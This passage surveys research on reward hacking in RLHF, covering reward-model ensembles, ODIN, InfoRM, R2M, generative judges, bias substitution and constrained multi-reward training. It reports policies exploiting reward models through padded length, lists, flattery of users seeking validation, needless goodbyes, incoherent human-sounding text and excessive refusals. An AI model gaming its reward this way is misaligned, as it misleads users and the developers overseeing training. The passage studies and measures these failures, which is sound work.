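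In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but stopped it only when combined with a KL penalty. A penalty coefficient of 0.01 was enough, with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced quality.

These results are encouraging, but random label flips are easy for an ensemble to handle. They don't push all the models in the same direction, whereas a real preference for long or agreeable replies would.

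### Errors that all the models share

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and also varied the pretrained language model, whereas most ensembles start from a single one. They pretrained five versions of T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each version five times, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size.

The 25 reward models scored almost the same on ordinary test comparisons. For assistant conversations, the largest ones averaged 69.2% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 replies, they chose different ones more than half the time. Reward models with the same pretraining tended to overrate each other's choices. This weakens the two-model test that Bai and colleagues used to detect over-optimisation. Both of their reward models came from base models trained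 on the same data, so the gap they measured may understate the problem.

Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members had different pretraining. On Reddit summaries, picking the best of several candidates with a single large reward model beat the original policy 85.3% of the time. Five reward models with the same pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and five with different pretraining raised it to 90%. Averaging the models' scores worked about as well as any other way of combining them, and taking the minimum was worse, so the case for cautious rules is weaker here than in the experiment with a gold model. Under reinforcement learning, quality still fell in some runs with varied pretraining. A judge model that had not seen the comparison data detected more of these falls than one that had.

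The researchers then looked for habits that every member of the ensemble rewarded. In assistant conversations, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies contained a list. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's replies did. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. When the reward was based on factual consistency, the policy's summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers.

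The raters showed no sign of preferring lists, so the reward models must all have made the same wrong extrapolation from data that did not support it. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that disagreement within an ensemble indicates uncertainty well in borderline cases but poorly far from the training data, which is where optimisation takes the policy.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) fits these results, proving that as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on it converges to the best policy for the members' average score. That average is true quality if the members' errors cancel, but if they share a bias, the policy converges to one that exploits it. For example, suppose each model's score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 and a shared error of 0.5. Averaging five models reduces the independent part to 0.45 and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.1,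 but the shared 0.5 remains.

An ensemble of reward models would probably not have stopped Meta's chatbot from saying goodbye too often. Farewells received more hearts in the training data, so every model trained on that data would have learned to favour them.

### Taking length out of the score

Developers can try to remove a shared bias once they have identified it. ODIN (Chen et al., 2024) does this for response length. Its reward model has two output layers, or heads, which read the same internal features. Training encourages one head's score to rise with length and the other's to be uncorrelated with it, while fitting the sum of the two scores to the raters' choices. The developers then discard the length head and train the policy on the other, the content head.

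For example, a long reply might outscore a short one by 1 point, of which 0.7 comes from the length head and 0.3 from the content head. The full model predicts that raters will choose the long reply 73% of the time. The content head alone predicts 57%, so training the policy on that head encourages long replies much less.

ODIN assumes that quality can be separated from length. Some long answers are better because they explain more, and a content head that must be uncorrelated with length may score them too low. ODIN also corrects only for length bias, so a preference for flattery would stay in the content head.

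### Giving the reward model less to exploit

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* describes InfoRM, a reward model that does not require developers to name the bias. InfoRM passes each reply through an information bottleneck, a compact set of numerical features with random noise added, and calculates the score from those features alone. Training penalises the model for the information it keeps about the reply, so a feature is worth keeping only if it improves the prediction of raters' choices enough to outweigh the penalty.

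Tests of InfoRM used four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. On familiar comparisons, InfoRM was about as accurate as an ordinary reward model, scoring 73.7% against 73.6% on helpfulness with Llama 2. On RewardBench, a collection of less familiar comparisons, it scored 68.7% against 64.9%. After reinforcement learning, GPT-4 was used as a judge. It rated the InfoRM-trained Llama 2 better than one trained with an ordinary reward model on 58.5% of helpfulness prompts and worse on 13.9%, with the rest tied. Against a version trained on the mean score of an ensemble of reward models, the figures were 49.2% and 15.3%. The InfoRM-trained model also gave shorter replies and refused fewer harmless requests.

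InfoRM did less well on harmlessness prompts. Its win rate still declined late in training, and an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty won more comparisons than InfoRM for two of the four language models.

The compressed features can also help detect reward hacking during training. The researchers had GPT-4 label replies as hacked if they showed common faults such as excessive caution, wordiness, repetition or missing the point. The features of these replies lay far from those of replies the policy gave before reinforcement learning. The researchers measured this with Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each feature normally varies. A shift of 0.5 is half a standard deviation for a feature whose standard deviation is 1, but five standard deviations for one whose standard deviation is 0.1. They flagged a reply if chance would produce a distance that large less than 1% of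 the time. With an ordinary reward model, the share of flagged replies stayed low early in training and then rose sharply, so developers could use it to decide when to stop.

They can also subtract the distance from the reward. On harmlessness prompts, InfoRM with this penalty beat the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty for all four language models. The method depends on the bottleneck, because hacked replies did not stand out reliably in the features of an ordinary reward model.

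There are two reasons for caution. First, compression removes information that doesn't predict raters' choices, but flattery does predict them, so a preference for it could survive. Second, a mild hack need not be an outlier. For example, a farewell that the original policy already sends occasionally might look normal.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, also restrict what the score can contain. Their reward model describes each reply by a set of non-negative factors, multiplies each factor by a non-negative weight that is the same for all replies, and adds the results to get the score. Training favours explanations in which most factors and weights are close to zero, and it estimates a range of plausible values for each. A factor that tracks length may be large in a long reply but add almost nothing to the score,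 because its weight is tiny.

In about a quarter of the test comparisons, the factors alone would have ranked the wrong reply higher, and the weights corrected the ranking. On a benchmark where the worse reply is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score was 0.488 for an ordinary reward model and 0.123 for this one, even though it had no instruction to ignore length.

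There is less evidence from actual policies. Two experts compared 50 pairs of replies from a Llama 3.1 model before and after training with this reward. On average they preferred the trained version 51% of the time and the original 31%, but the margin was much smaller for one expert (52% to 42%) than for the other (50% to 20%). The comparison also shows only that the training helped. To find out whether the new reward model was the reason, the experts would have had to compare these replies with those from a model trained with an ordinary reward model.

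### A reward model that follows the policy

All of these reward models stay fixed while the policy changes. Retraining them on fresh human comparisons helps but is slow and expensive. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes R2M, a cheaper update that needs no new human labels.

As a policy processes a reply, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Huang and colleagues found that hidden states differ more between preferred and rejected replies than between replies with the same label, so they carry some information about quality. R2M adds a small module that feeds the policy's hidden states into the reward model, and relies on it more as training goes on. After each policy update, the reward model labels the reply it scored highest for each message as preferred and the one it scored lowest as rejected, then adjusts the module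 and its own scoring layer to widen the gap between their scores. The rest of the reward model stays frozen.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 trained with R2M had a length-adjusted win rate of 34.5% on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, compared with 28.4% after ordinary training. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the win rate to 25.4%, so the module was evidently using them. R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from 72.3% to 78.6%.

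A reward model that learns from its own rankings can reinforce its errors. If it overrates apologies, for example, it will often rank an apology first, and the update will raise the score of apologies further. One of the controls run by Huang and colleagues suggests that this risk is real. When they retrained only the scoring layer on its own rankings, without the hidden states, the win rate on summaries fell from 75.3% to 66.9%, whereas with the hidden states it rose to 81.6%.

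R2M's policies also moved further from the reference model than ordinary ones. The researchers take the policies' better results as a sign that the reward model had become harder to exploit. That is plausible, but final win rates can't show whether quality had already peaked and begun to fall.

### A judge that compares replies

*Echo-N1*, a December 2025 report on a companion chatbot with 32 billion parameters, gives the clearest warning about choosing a reward model by its test accuracy. The report compares two reward models for empathetic conversation, trained on the same preferences. One is a conventional model with 72 billion parameters that outputs a score. The other is a generative judge, a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It first infers from the conversation what the user is like and needs, then decides whether the policy's reply suits that user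 better than a fixed reference answer. The reply earns 1 point if it does and 0 otherwise.

The conventional reward model chose correctly in 98.0% of the test comparisons, against 93.3% for the generative judge, although the judge had to pick the right reply in both orders to count as correct. When the developers trained policies against the two models, the conventional one failed almost at once, with replies growing to the maximum length within a few steps. The preferred replies in its training data were usually longer, and length was apparently one of the easiest learned preferences to exploit. With the generative judge, the reward rose steadily without a similar jump in length.

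The reference answer and the all-or-nothing score probably both help. A continuous score lets a reply that already beats the reference earn more by getting longer, which an all-or-nothing score prevents. When the developers tried each change on the conventional model, comparing replies with a reference answer delayed the hacking from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. All-or-nothing scores also delayed it, but neither change prevented it. The judge's reasoning is therefore a likely cause of the difference. A second reward, for sounding human, may also have contributed, because the developers used it with the judge and do not make clear whether they also used it with the conventional model.

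Generative judges can be hacked even though they reason. The developers built two for the second reward, which had to tell human messages from machine-written ones. One saw only the message, and the other also saw the conversation. The message-only judge was slightly more accurate on the standard test (90.8% against 89.5%) and far more accurate on a set of difficult examples (90.6% against 31.3%). But when it was used as the reward, the policy hacked it severely by writing natural-sounding sentences that made no sense in the conversation, so the developers had to use the other judge despite its worse test results.

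### Removing one bias can feed another

Removing one bias from a reward model can lead the policy to exploit another, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. This can happen because features such as length, confidence and flattery correlate with one another and partly indicate quality.

The effect also depends on the chatbot, which a fixed test set leaves out. Suppose there are three kinds of reply: long and careful, short and careful, and short and overconfident. The reward model gives them 2, 0 and 1 points. The developers then subtract 2 points from long replies, so the scores become 0, 0 and 1. This removes the length bias, as any benchmark for it will show. The table shows how often the best policy under a KL penalty gives overconfident replies when β is 0.5, for two reference models whose careful replies are half long and half short.

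| Overconfident replies | Reference model | Trained before the repair | Trained after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chatbot | 1% | 0.3% | 7% |
| Second chatbot | 30% | 10% | 76% |

The same repair causes a small problem in one chatbot and ruins the other, but the benchmark results are identical because the benchmark contains neither chatbot's replies. In a proof that takes this further, Lamparth and colleagues hold the reward model, the repair, the test set and true quality fixed, and construct four reference models that lead to different outcomes. With the first, the repair works. With the second, quality improves but a different bias also changes. With the third, a different bias takes over and quality does not improve. With the fourth, the repair removes something useful and quality falls.

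The length-penalty experiment described earlier is a real case of substitution. As the penalty increased, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's replies shrank from 204 tokens to 170 on average. Its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, probably because hedging takes extra words, while the share of open-ended factual questions it answered correctly fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only that would have thought the penalty had worked.

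Penalising length may also encourage flattery. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posters whom forum users had judged to be at fault. Replies that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, so a length penalty could favour them. However, the penalty in the experiment did not significantly change sycophancy.

Lamparth and colleagues also re-examined a published correction for length. Across all replies in one collection, it cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-*n* chooses among replies to the same message. When replies were compared that way after the correction, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter ones, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before. On mathematics problems, all five reward models tested favoured longer replies. The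 overall correlation was close to zero partly because it combined conversations with different relationships between length and score.

Few researchers have looked for such side effects. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on removing biases. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the fall appeared only in the new tests. Another 12 report that quality improved after optimisation but do not report what happened to a stated list of other biases. The remaining 13 did not measure the change in quality after optimisation, and none of the 30 measured the policy's confidence. Nobody can therefore tell from the published evidence whether the repairs worked as intended.

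To check a repair, developers can optimise against the repaired reward model and examine the replies for other biases. Lamparth and colleagues recommend comparing these with replies optimised against the unrepaired model, using best-of-*n* or a short run of reinforcement learning. They also recommend repeating the test with at least two reference models from different families and reporting whether the repair changed the spread of the scores. They prove that these measurements are enough to distinguish the four outcomes, but only for the biases that developers measure. If the pressure moves to a bias they didn't measure, such as needless goodbyes, the repair will still appear to have worked.

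## Are several rewards safer than one?

After developers repair a reward model, optimisation can exploit a quality that they didn't measure. They can respond by measuring more qualities, each with its own reward model (unlike an ensemble, whose members all score the same quality), and training the policy on all of the scores. Whether this stops an exploit depends largely on how they combine the scores.

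### Adding the scores

Developers usually combine several rewards by multiplying each score by a weight and adding the results. Suppose reply A scores 0.9 for warmth and 0.3 for helpfulness, and reply B scores 0.5 for warmth and 0.7 for helpfulness. With a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and *w* on warmth, A totals 0.9*w* + 0.21 and B totals 0.5*w* + 0.49, so A has the higher total when *w* is above 0.7. If the developers instead reject any reply that scores below 0.6 for helpfulness, A is rejected whatever the weight on warmth.

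A small weight doesn't protect against a large error. With *w* at 0.3, B beats A by 0.64 to 0.48. But if the warmth model wrongly gives a string of endearments a score of 3, that reply beats both with a total of 0.97, even if its helpfulness score is 0.1. The floor would exclude this reply too.

Lee, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Investigation of Sentiment Controllable Chatbot*, used a weighted sum of a sentiment score and two coherence measures to make a small chatbot more positive without making it incoherent. The first coherence measure was the average log probability per word that a separate model gave the reply, given the user's message. The second was a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the message and the reply belonged together. The table shows the results on Chinese conversations, measured with retrained copies of the same models. Higher is better in every column.

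| Weights (coherence 1, coherence 2, sentiment) | Coherence 1 | Coherence 2 | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | −8.60 | 0.664 | 0.330 |
| 0, 0, 1 | −9.52 | 0.589 | 0.992 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | −8.81 | 0.587 | 0.778 |
| 0.8, 0, 0.2 | −8.42 | 0.588 | 0.658 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | −8.84 | 0.641 | 0.779 |

Rewarding sentiment alone lowered both coherence scores. Adding the first coherence measure to the reward restored its score but did not improve the second, which recovered only when it had its own weight in the reward.

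Thirty graduate students then rated chatbots trained with the weights in the last row. Their coherence ratings hardly changed on the Chinese conversations (0.782 before and 0.777 after). On the English ones, the ratings fell from 0.548 to 0.346 while the second automatic measure, which was supposed to protect coherence, rose from 0.762 to 0.792, so that measure had also become a flawed proxy.

Combining several rewards can produce a worse chatbot than using one. In the second MIT test described earlier, raters liked the chatbot trained on all the rewards together less than any chatbot trained on a single reward.

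Developers can also misjudge how much each reward counts if they look only at the weights. If warmth scores vary by 10 points between replies and helpfulness scores by 1, equal weights give warmth ten times the influence. *JudgePanel* (2026), which trains AI judges with several rewards, deals with this by standardising each reward before adding them. For each group of answers to the same prompt, it subtracts the group's average score on that reward and divides by the standard deviation of the scores. This makes the weights comparable, but a high score on one quality can still make up for a low score on another.

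### Holding each score at its useful level

If a score stops being a good guide above a certain level, training could raise it to that level and hold it there. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on dialogue in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They gave GPT-2 up to five turns of an everyday conversation from DailyDialog and had it write the next one. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the reply matched the wording of the real next turn, allowing for synonyms. The other came from a classifier and was 1 if the reply's intent, such as informing or asking, matched that of the real turn, and 0 if not.

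As a stand-in for true quality, the researchers averaged six other automatic measures, three for overlap with the real turn and three for variety and length. They chose measures that would rise and then fall as the rewards increased, because they wanted to study over-optimisation rather than imitate human judgement.

They first trained policies on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty. In both cases the quality score rose and then fell, and the researchers call the reward value at the peak the proxy point. They then plotted quality against both rewards at once and fitted a smooth surface. The surface peaked at 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, which differed from the separate proxy points. The two rewards are correlated, so training on one also changes the other, and the level at which each stops being useful depends on both.

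To hold the rewards at these levels, the researchers used Lagrange multipliers, which are weights that training adjusts as it goes. In simplified form, the policy maximises

μ₁ × (METEOR − 0.23) + μ₂ × (intent − 0.48) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

If the METEOR score is below 0.23, training raises μ₁, which increases the policy's reward for improving the score. If the score is above 0.23, μ₁ falls and can become negative, in which case the policy loses reward for raising the score further. Once both rewards are on target, training only has to keep the policy close to the reference model.

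Replies A and B show how training sets a multiplier. Suppose the policy maximises warmth, subject to a floor of 0.6 on average helpfulness. When the multiplier on helpfulness is zero, the policy sends A. Helpfulness is then only 0.3, so the multiplier rises. At 1 the two replies are worth the same, and above 1 the policy switches to B. Helpfulness is then 0.7, which is above the floor, so the multiplier falls again. The developers choose the floor, and training adjusts the weight to about 1. A weakness of the method is that the policy may keep switching between replies. Moskovitz and colleagues note that the theory guarantees only that the averages over training settle down, and they had to limit the size of the multipliers to keep training stable.

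The experiments compared several versions with ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed weighted sum, allowing ten preliminary runs either to choose the weights or to find the proxy points. The version that held both rewards exactly at their proxy points had the best final quality. One that treated the proxy points as minimums came close, but its intent score rose too high. A third version, which maximised the weighted sum while keeping each reward below its proxy point, did less well, probably because these two aims conflicted and made training unstable. When training ran three times as long as planned, the version with exact targets was also more stable than the fixed weighted sum.

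The targets had to be fairly accurate. Targets 10% too low made quality level off early, and targets 10% too high brought back over-optimisation. Targets from the joint surface worked better than those from the two separate peaks.

Finding the targets in advance takes many training runs, so the researchers also tried searching for them within a single run. The program trained towards one pair of targets, checked the quality score, and moved the targets in whichever direction seemed to improve it. This worked well with much less computing, although the search sometimes stopped at a peak in the score that wasn't the highest. The search also beat the weighted sum when the researchers added a third reward, BLEU, but this is a weaker test because BLEU is also one of the six measures in the quality score.

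Every version of the method needs some access to true quality. In this experiment, true quality was a formula that the program could evaluate any number of times, while a developer would have to pay people to judge replies throughout training. A target also doesn't prevent a hack that appears before the score reaches the target. For example, Meta's chatbot said "bye" more often even when hearts had far less weight than helpfulness and safety.

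### A limit on average harm

A limit makes sense only if the score has a fixed zero, which Bradley–Terry scores lack because only the differences between them matter. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, solved this by having crowdworkers label each reply as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. The workers also ranked replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model learned the helpfulness rankings, and a separate cost model learned the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, so that harmful replies have a cost above zero and safe ones a cost below zero.

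The workers also agreed with one another more often when they were asked separate questions. They agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

Ideally, every reply would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues found this too hard to enforce in reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. A Lagrange multiplier rises when the average is too high and falls when the policy is safe enough. The decrease matters because a policy that keeps earning reward for harmlessness can end up refusing everything, as the early Anthropic assistant tended to do.

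Limiting only the average is a serious compromise. If 90% of replies have a cost of −2 and 10% have a cost of 10, the average is −0.8 and the policy passes, even though one reply in ten is very harmful. Similarly, a floor of 0.6 on average helpfulness allows the chatbot to send reply A a quarter of the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that the method does not guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several successors that replace the average with a stricter condition, such as meeting the limit with a stated level of confidence.

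Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca, a chatbot with 7 billion parameters, in three rounds, with new comparisons each time. Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of the original model's replies to the test prompts as harmful and 2.45% of the final model's. Human evaluators also found the final model more helpful. These results don't show how much the constraint contributed, because each round also added new data, including prompts that the researchers wrote to provoke harmful replies.

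The better test of the constraint is a comparison with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but did worse than the adjustable multiplier. GPT-4 was the judge. Each conversation was a single exchange, so the experiment can't show whether the constraint holds over a long conversation.

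### Rewarding replies that are good at everything

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, keep the sum but change what goes into it. For each quality, they choose a reference reply that is good enough. The difference between a reply's score and the reference reply's score then gives the probability, by the Bradley–Terry formula, that a rater would prefer the reply. The transformed reward is the logarithm of that probability:

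*u* = log σ(*r* − *r*_ref), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If raters judge each quality independently, the sum is therefore the logarithm of the probability that the reply is good enough in every respect. The table compares two of the paper's example replies.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of beating the reference on helpfulness | 0.90 | 0.45 |
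| Probability of beating the reference on harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Sum of ordinary scores, measured from the references | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Probability of beating both references | 0.81 | 0.45 |

The ordinary sum is the same for both replies, because reply 2's extra harmlessness exactly offsets its lack of helpfulness. With the transformed reward and β at 1, training favours reply 1 by a factor of 1.8.

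The transformation also removes most of the incentive to raise a score that is already high. Suppose one reply beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With β at 1, the ordinary score makes the second reply about 10 times as probable relative to the first, and the transformed score only 1.01 times. A reward model is hardly accurate enough to distinguish two such replies, so the ordinary score mostly amplifies noise.

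Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The transformed reward beat the ordinary one at every level of divergence, both for each quality alone and for the two combined. For the combination, it was already ahead at low divergence, where there was little reward hacking, so balancing the qualities seems to help even apart from reducing hacking. The gap widened at high divergence. The policy trained on the transformed reward also relied much less on two known shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

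The judges were two language models. One had been trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models, so it could have missed any bias in that data.

### Judges that can veto a reply

A limit on each reply, like the floor that excluded reply A, needs a judge that can reject individual replies. Xu and colleagues at Meta took this approach in *The Perfect Blend* (2024). *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes their method as a combination of fixed rules and language models acting as judges. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) gives a formal version in which a reply is acceptable only if it satisfies every constraint. The policy maximises its reward subject to these constraints and a cap on its KL divergence from the reference model.

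The method doesn't let warmth make up for failing the helpfulness judge, or safe replies make up for a harmful one. It improved on standard reinforcement learning by 7.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 12.5% on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks that use language models as judges. Running several judges and reward models made training more expensive.

A veto depends on the judge's accuracy, and optimisation amplifies the judge's mistakes. Suppose the reference model sends replies like A and B equally often, and the helpfulness judge passes every B but wrongly passes 1% of the A's. A's then make up only about 1% of the replies that pass. But if the reward is for warmth and β is 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of an A by exp(0.4 / 0.1), or about 55, so A's make up 35% of the replies the chatbot sends.

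### New criteria for every turn

Each of these methods judges replies on the same qualities throughout a conversation. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, from September 2026, describes a system called CARE that writes new criteria for each turn. Before the chatbot replies, an 8-billion-parameter model reads the conversation and writes criteria for three kinds of empathy: understanding the situation, acknowledging feelings, and helping the user move forward. It also divides a total weight of 1 among the three. Another language model scores the reply on each criterion, and the weighted average is the reward.

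CARE is still a weighted sum, but its weights change with the conversation. When a parent blamed themself for a son's withdrawal, CARE gave the largest weight, 0.45, to acknowledging feelings. When another user was struggling with a leaking pipe and an unresponsive brother, it gave 0.45 to helping the user move forward and only 0.25 to acknowledging feelings.

The researchers used 1,500 examples to teach the model to write criteria, then refined it with 2,800 human comparisons of replies. They kept it fixed while training the 7-billion-parameter chatbot. The table compares CARE with RLVER's emotion reward and with MICA, another method for emotional support. This version of CARE kept RLVER's training procedure and replaced only the reward. Both benchmarks use simulated people.

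| Benchmark | AI judge | Before training | RLVER | MICA | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentientBench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1 | 46.5 | 79.0 | 91.4 |
| SentientBench | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6 | 53.1 | 83.5 | 98.9 |
| SentientBench | GPT-5.5 | 31.9 | 65.0 | 82.5 | 96.5 |
| EMPA | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.4 | 26.1 | 52.1 | 95.8 |
| EMPA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0 | 14.7 | 28.1 | 83.5 |
| EMPA | GPT-5.5 | 23.0 | 19.2 | 25.4 | 38.4 |

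CARE came first in every row, but the size of its lead on EMPA depends heavily on the judge. Its highest EMPA score came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is closely related to the DeepSeek model that supplied the training scores. GPT-5.5 gave it less than half that score.

Fifteen annotators with backgrounds in psychology also compared single replies without knowing which system wrote them. Leaving out ties, they chose CARE's reply 51.5% of the time, RLVER's 24.6% and MICA's 23.9%. This supports CARE's advantage, but not the large lead the AI judges gave MICA over RLVER. The annotators may have differed from the AI judges partly because they saw single replies instead of whole conversations.

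Changing the criteria from turn to turn did not work without human comparisons. Without them, the chatbot scored 28.2 on SentientBench with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge, well below RLVER. It scored 41.6 with human comparisons but a fixed set of criteria, and 64.2 with changing criteria but equal weights. The content of the criteria apparently mattered more than their exact weights.

On a third benchmark, EQBench3, CARE had the best overall score, but all three judges rated it less warm than MICA. GPT-5.5 scored its warmth at 7.8, compared with 10.6 for MICA and 9.7 for the model before training. The researchers interpret the results as a gain in substance more than in surface style. That may be an improvement, but the results also show that one quality can get worse while the overall score rises.

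They warn that a reward that adapts to the user can make a chatbot more persuasive as well as more supportive, and they advise developers to watch for manipulation and over-reliance. I think this warning deserves more weight than its place in the ethics statement suggests. In the Reddit experiment described earlier, a policy that knew what each simulated user wanted almost always endorsed those seeking validation. CARE is meant to respond to what users need, but it has to infer this from what they say, and the published tests don't report how it treats users who are in the wrong.

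### When several rewards fail together

Separate scores protect against an exploit only if at least one of them penalises it, and they can share a bias, as the members of an ensemble can. Wang, Tian and colleagues point out that a reward based on an AI judge inherits the judge's biases and blind spots. In CARE, one language model scores every criterion, so a bias towards confident or flattering replies could raise every score at once.

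Developers who replace weights with limits still have to choose where to set them. A floor of 0.3 on helpfulness would have allowed reply A, and a floor of 0.75 would have excluded B as well. In the log-sigmoid method, the choice of reference reply acts like a weight, since a higher reference for helpfulness makes training concentrate on helpfulness. Limits are easier to check, though, because developers can read replies that score just above 0.6 and decide whether they are good enough. They can't check a weight of 0.7 this way because no set of replies corresponds to it.

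Adding a reward can also weaken an existing safeguard, even if the safeguard itself is unchanged. Suppose the existing rewards score a flattering reply 0.2 points below an honest one, and a new reward for users' reactions scores it 0.3 points above. The flattering reply now scores 0.1 points higher in total. OpenAI suspected that something similar had happened in the GPT-4o update.

A constraint handles this problem better. If the developers in the earlier example double the reward for warmth, the multiplier on helpfulness rises from 1 to 2 and average helpfulness stays at 0.6. But the stronger reward also increases the incentive to produce replies that the helpfulness model overrates. A constraint also applies only to replies that its reward model scores. At Meta, the helpfulness model apparently didn't score the replies to the prompts used for hearts, so a floor on its score would not have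 stopped the needless goodbyes.

### Who judged the results

The evidence for constraints comes mostly from automated judges.

| Method | Judged by people | Judged automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment plus coherence (Lee and colleagues) | 30 graduate students | Retrained copies of the reward models |
| Targets for each reward (Moskovitz and colleagues) | – | Six text measures |
| Limit on average cost (Dai and colleagues) | Crowdworkers compared the models and labelled harmful replies | GPT-4 compared the limit with fixed weights |
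| Log-sigmoid sum (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues) | – | Two language models |
| Judges with a veto (Xu and colleagues) | – | Benchmarks with AI judges, plus mathematics and coding tests |
| New criteria each turn (CARE) | 15 annotators, one reply at a time | Three language models |

These results all come from students, crowdworkers and annotators judging replies for a study, or from automated judges, rather than from people using a chatbot for their own purposes. The direct comparisons between constraints and weighted sums used only automated judges. Meta did test a combined reward on the public, but it was an ordinary weighted sum.
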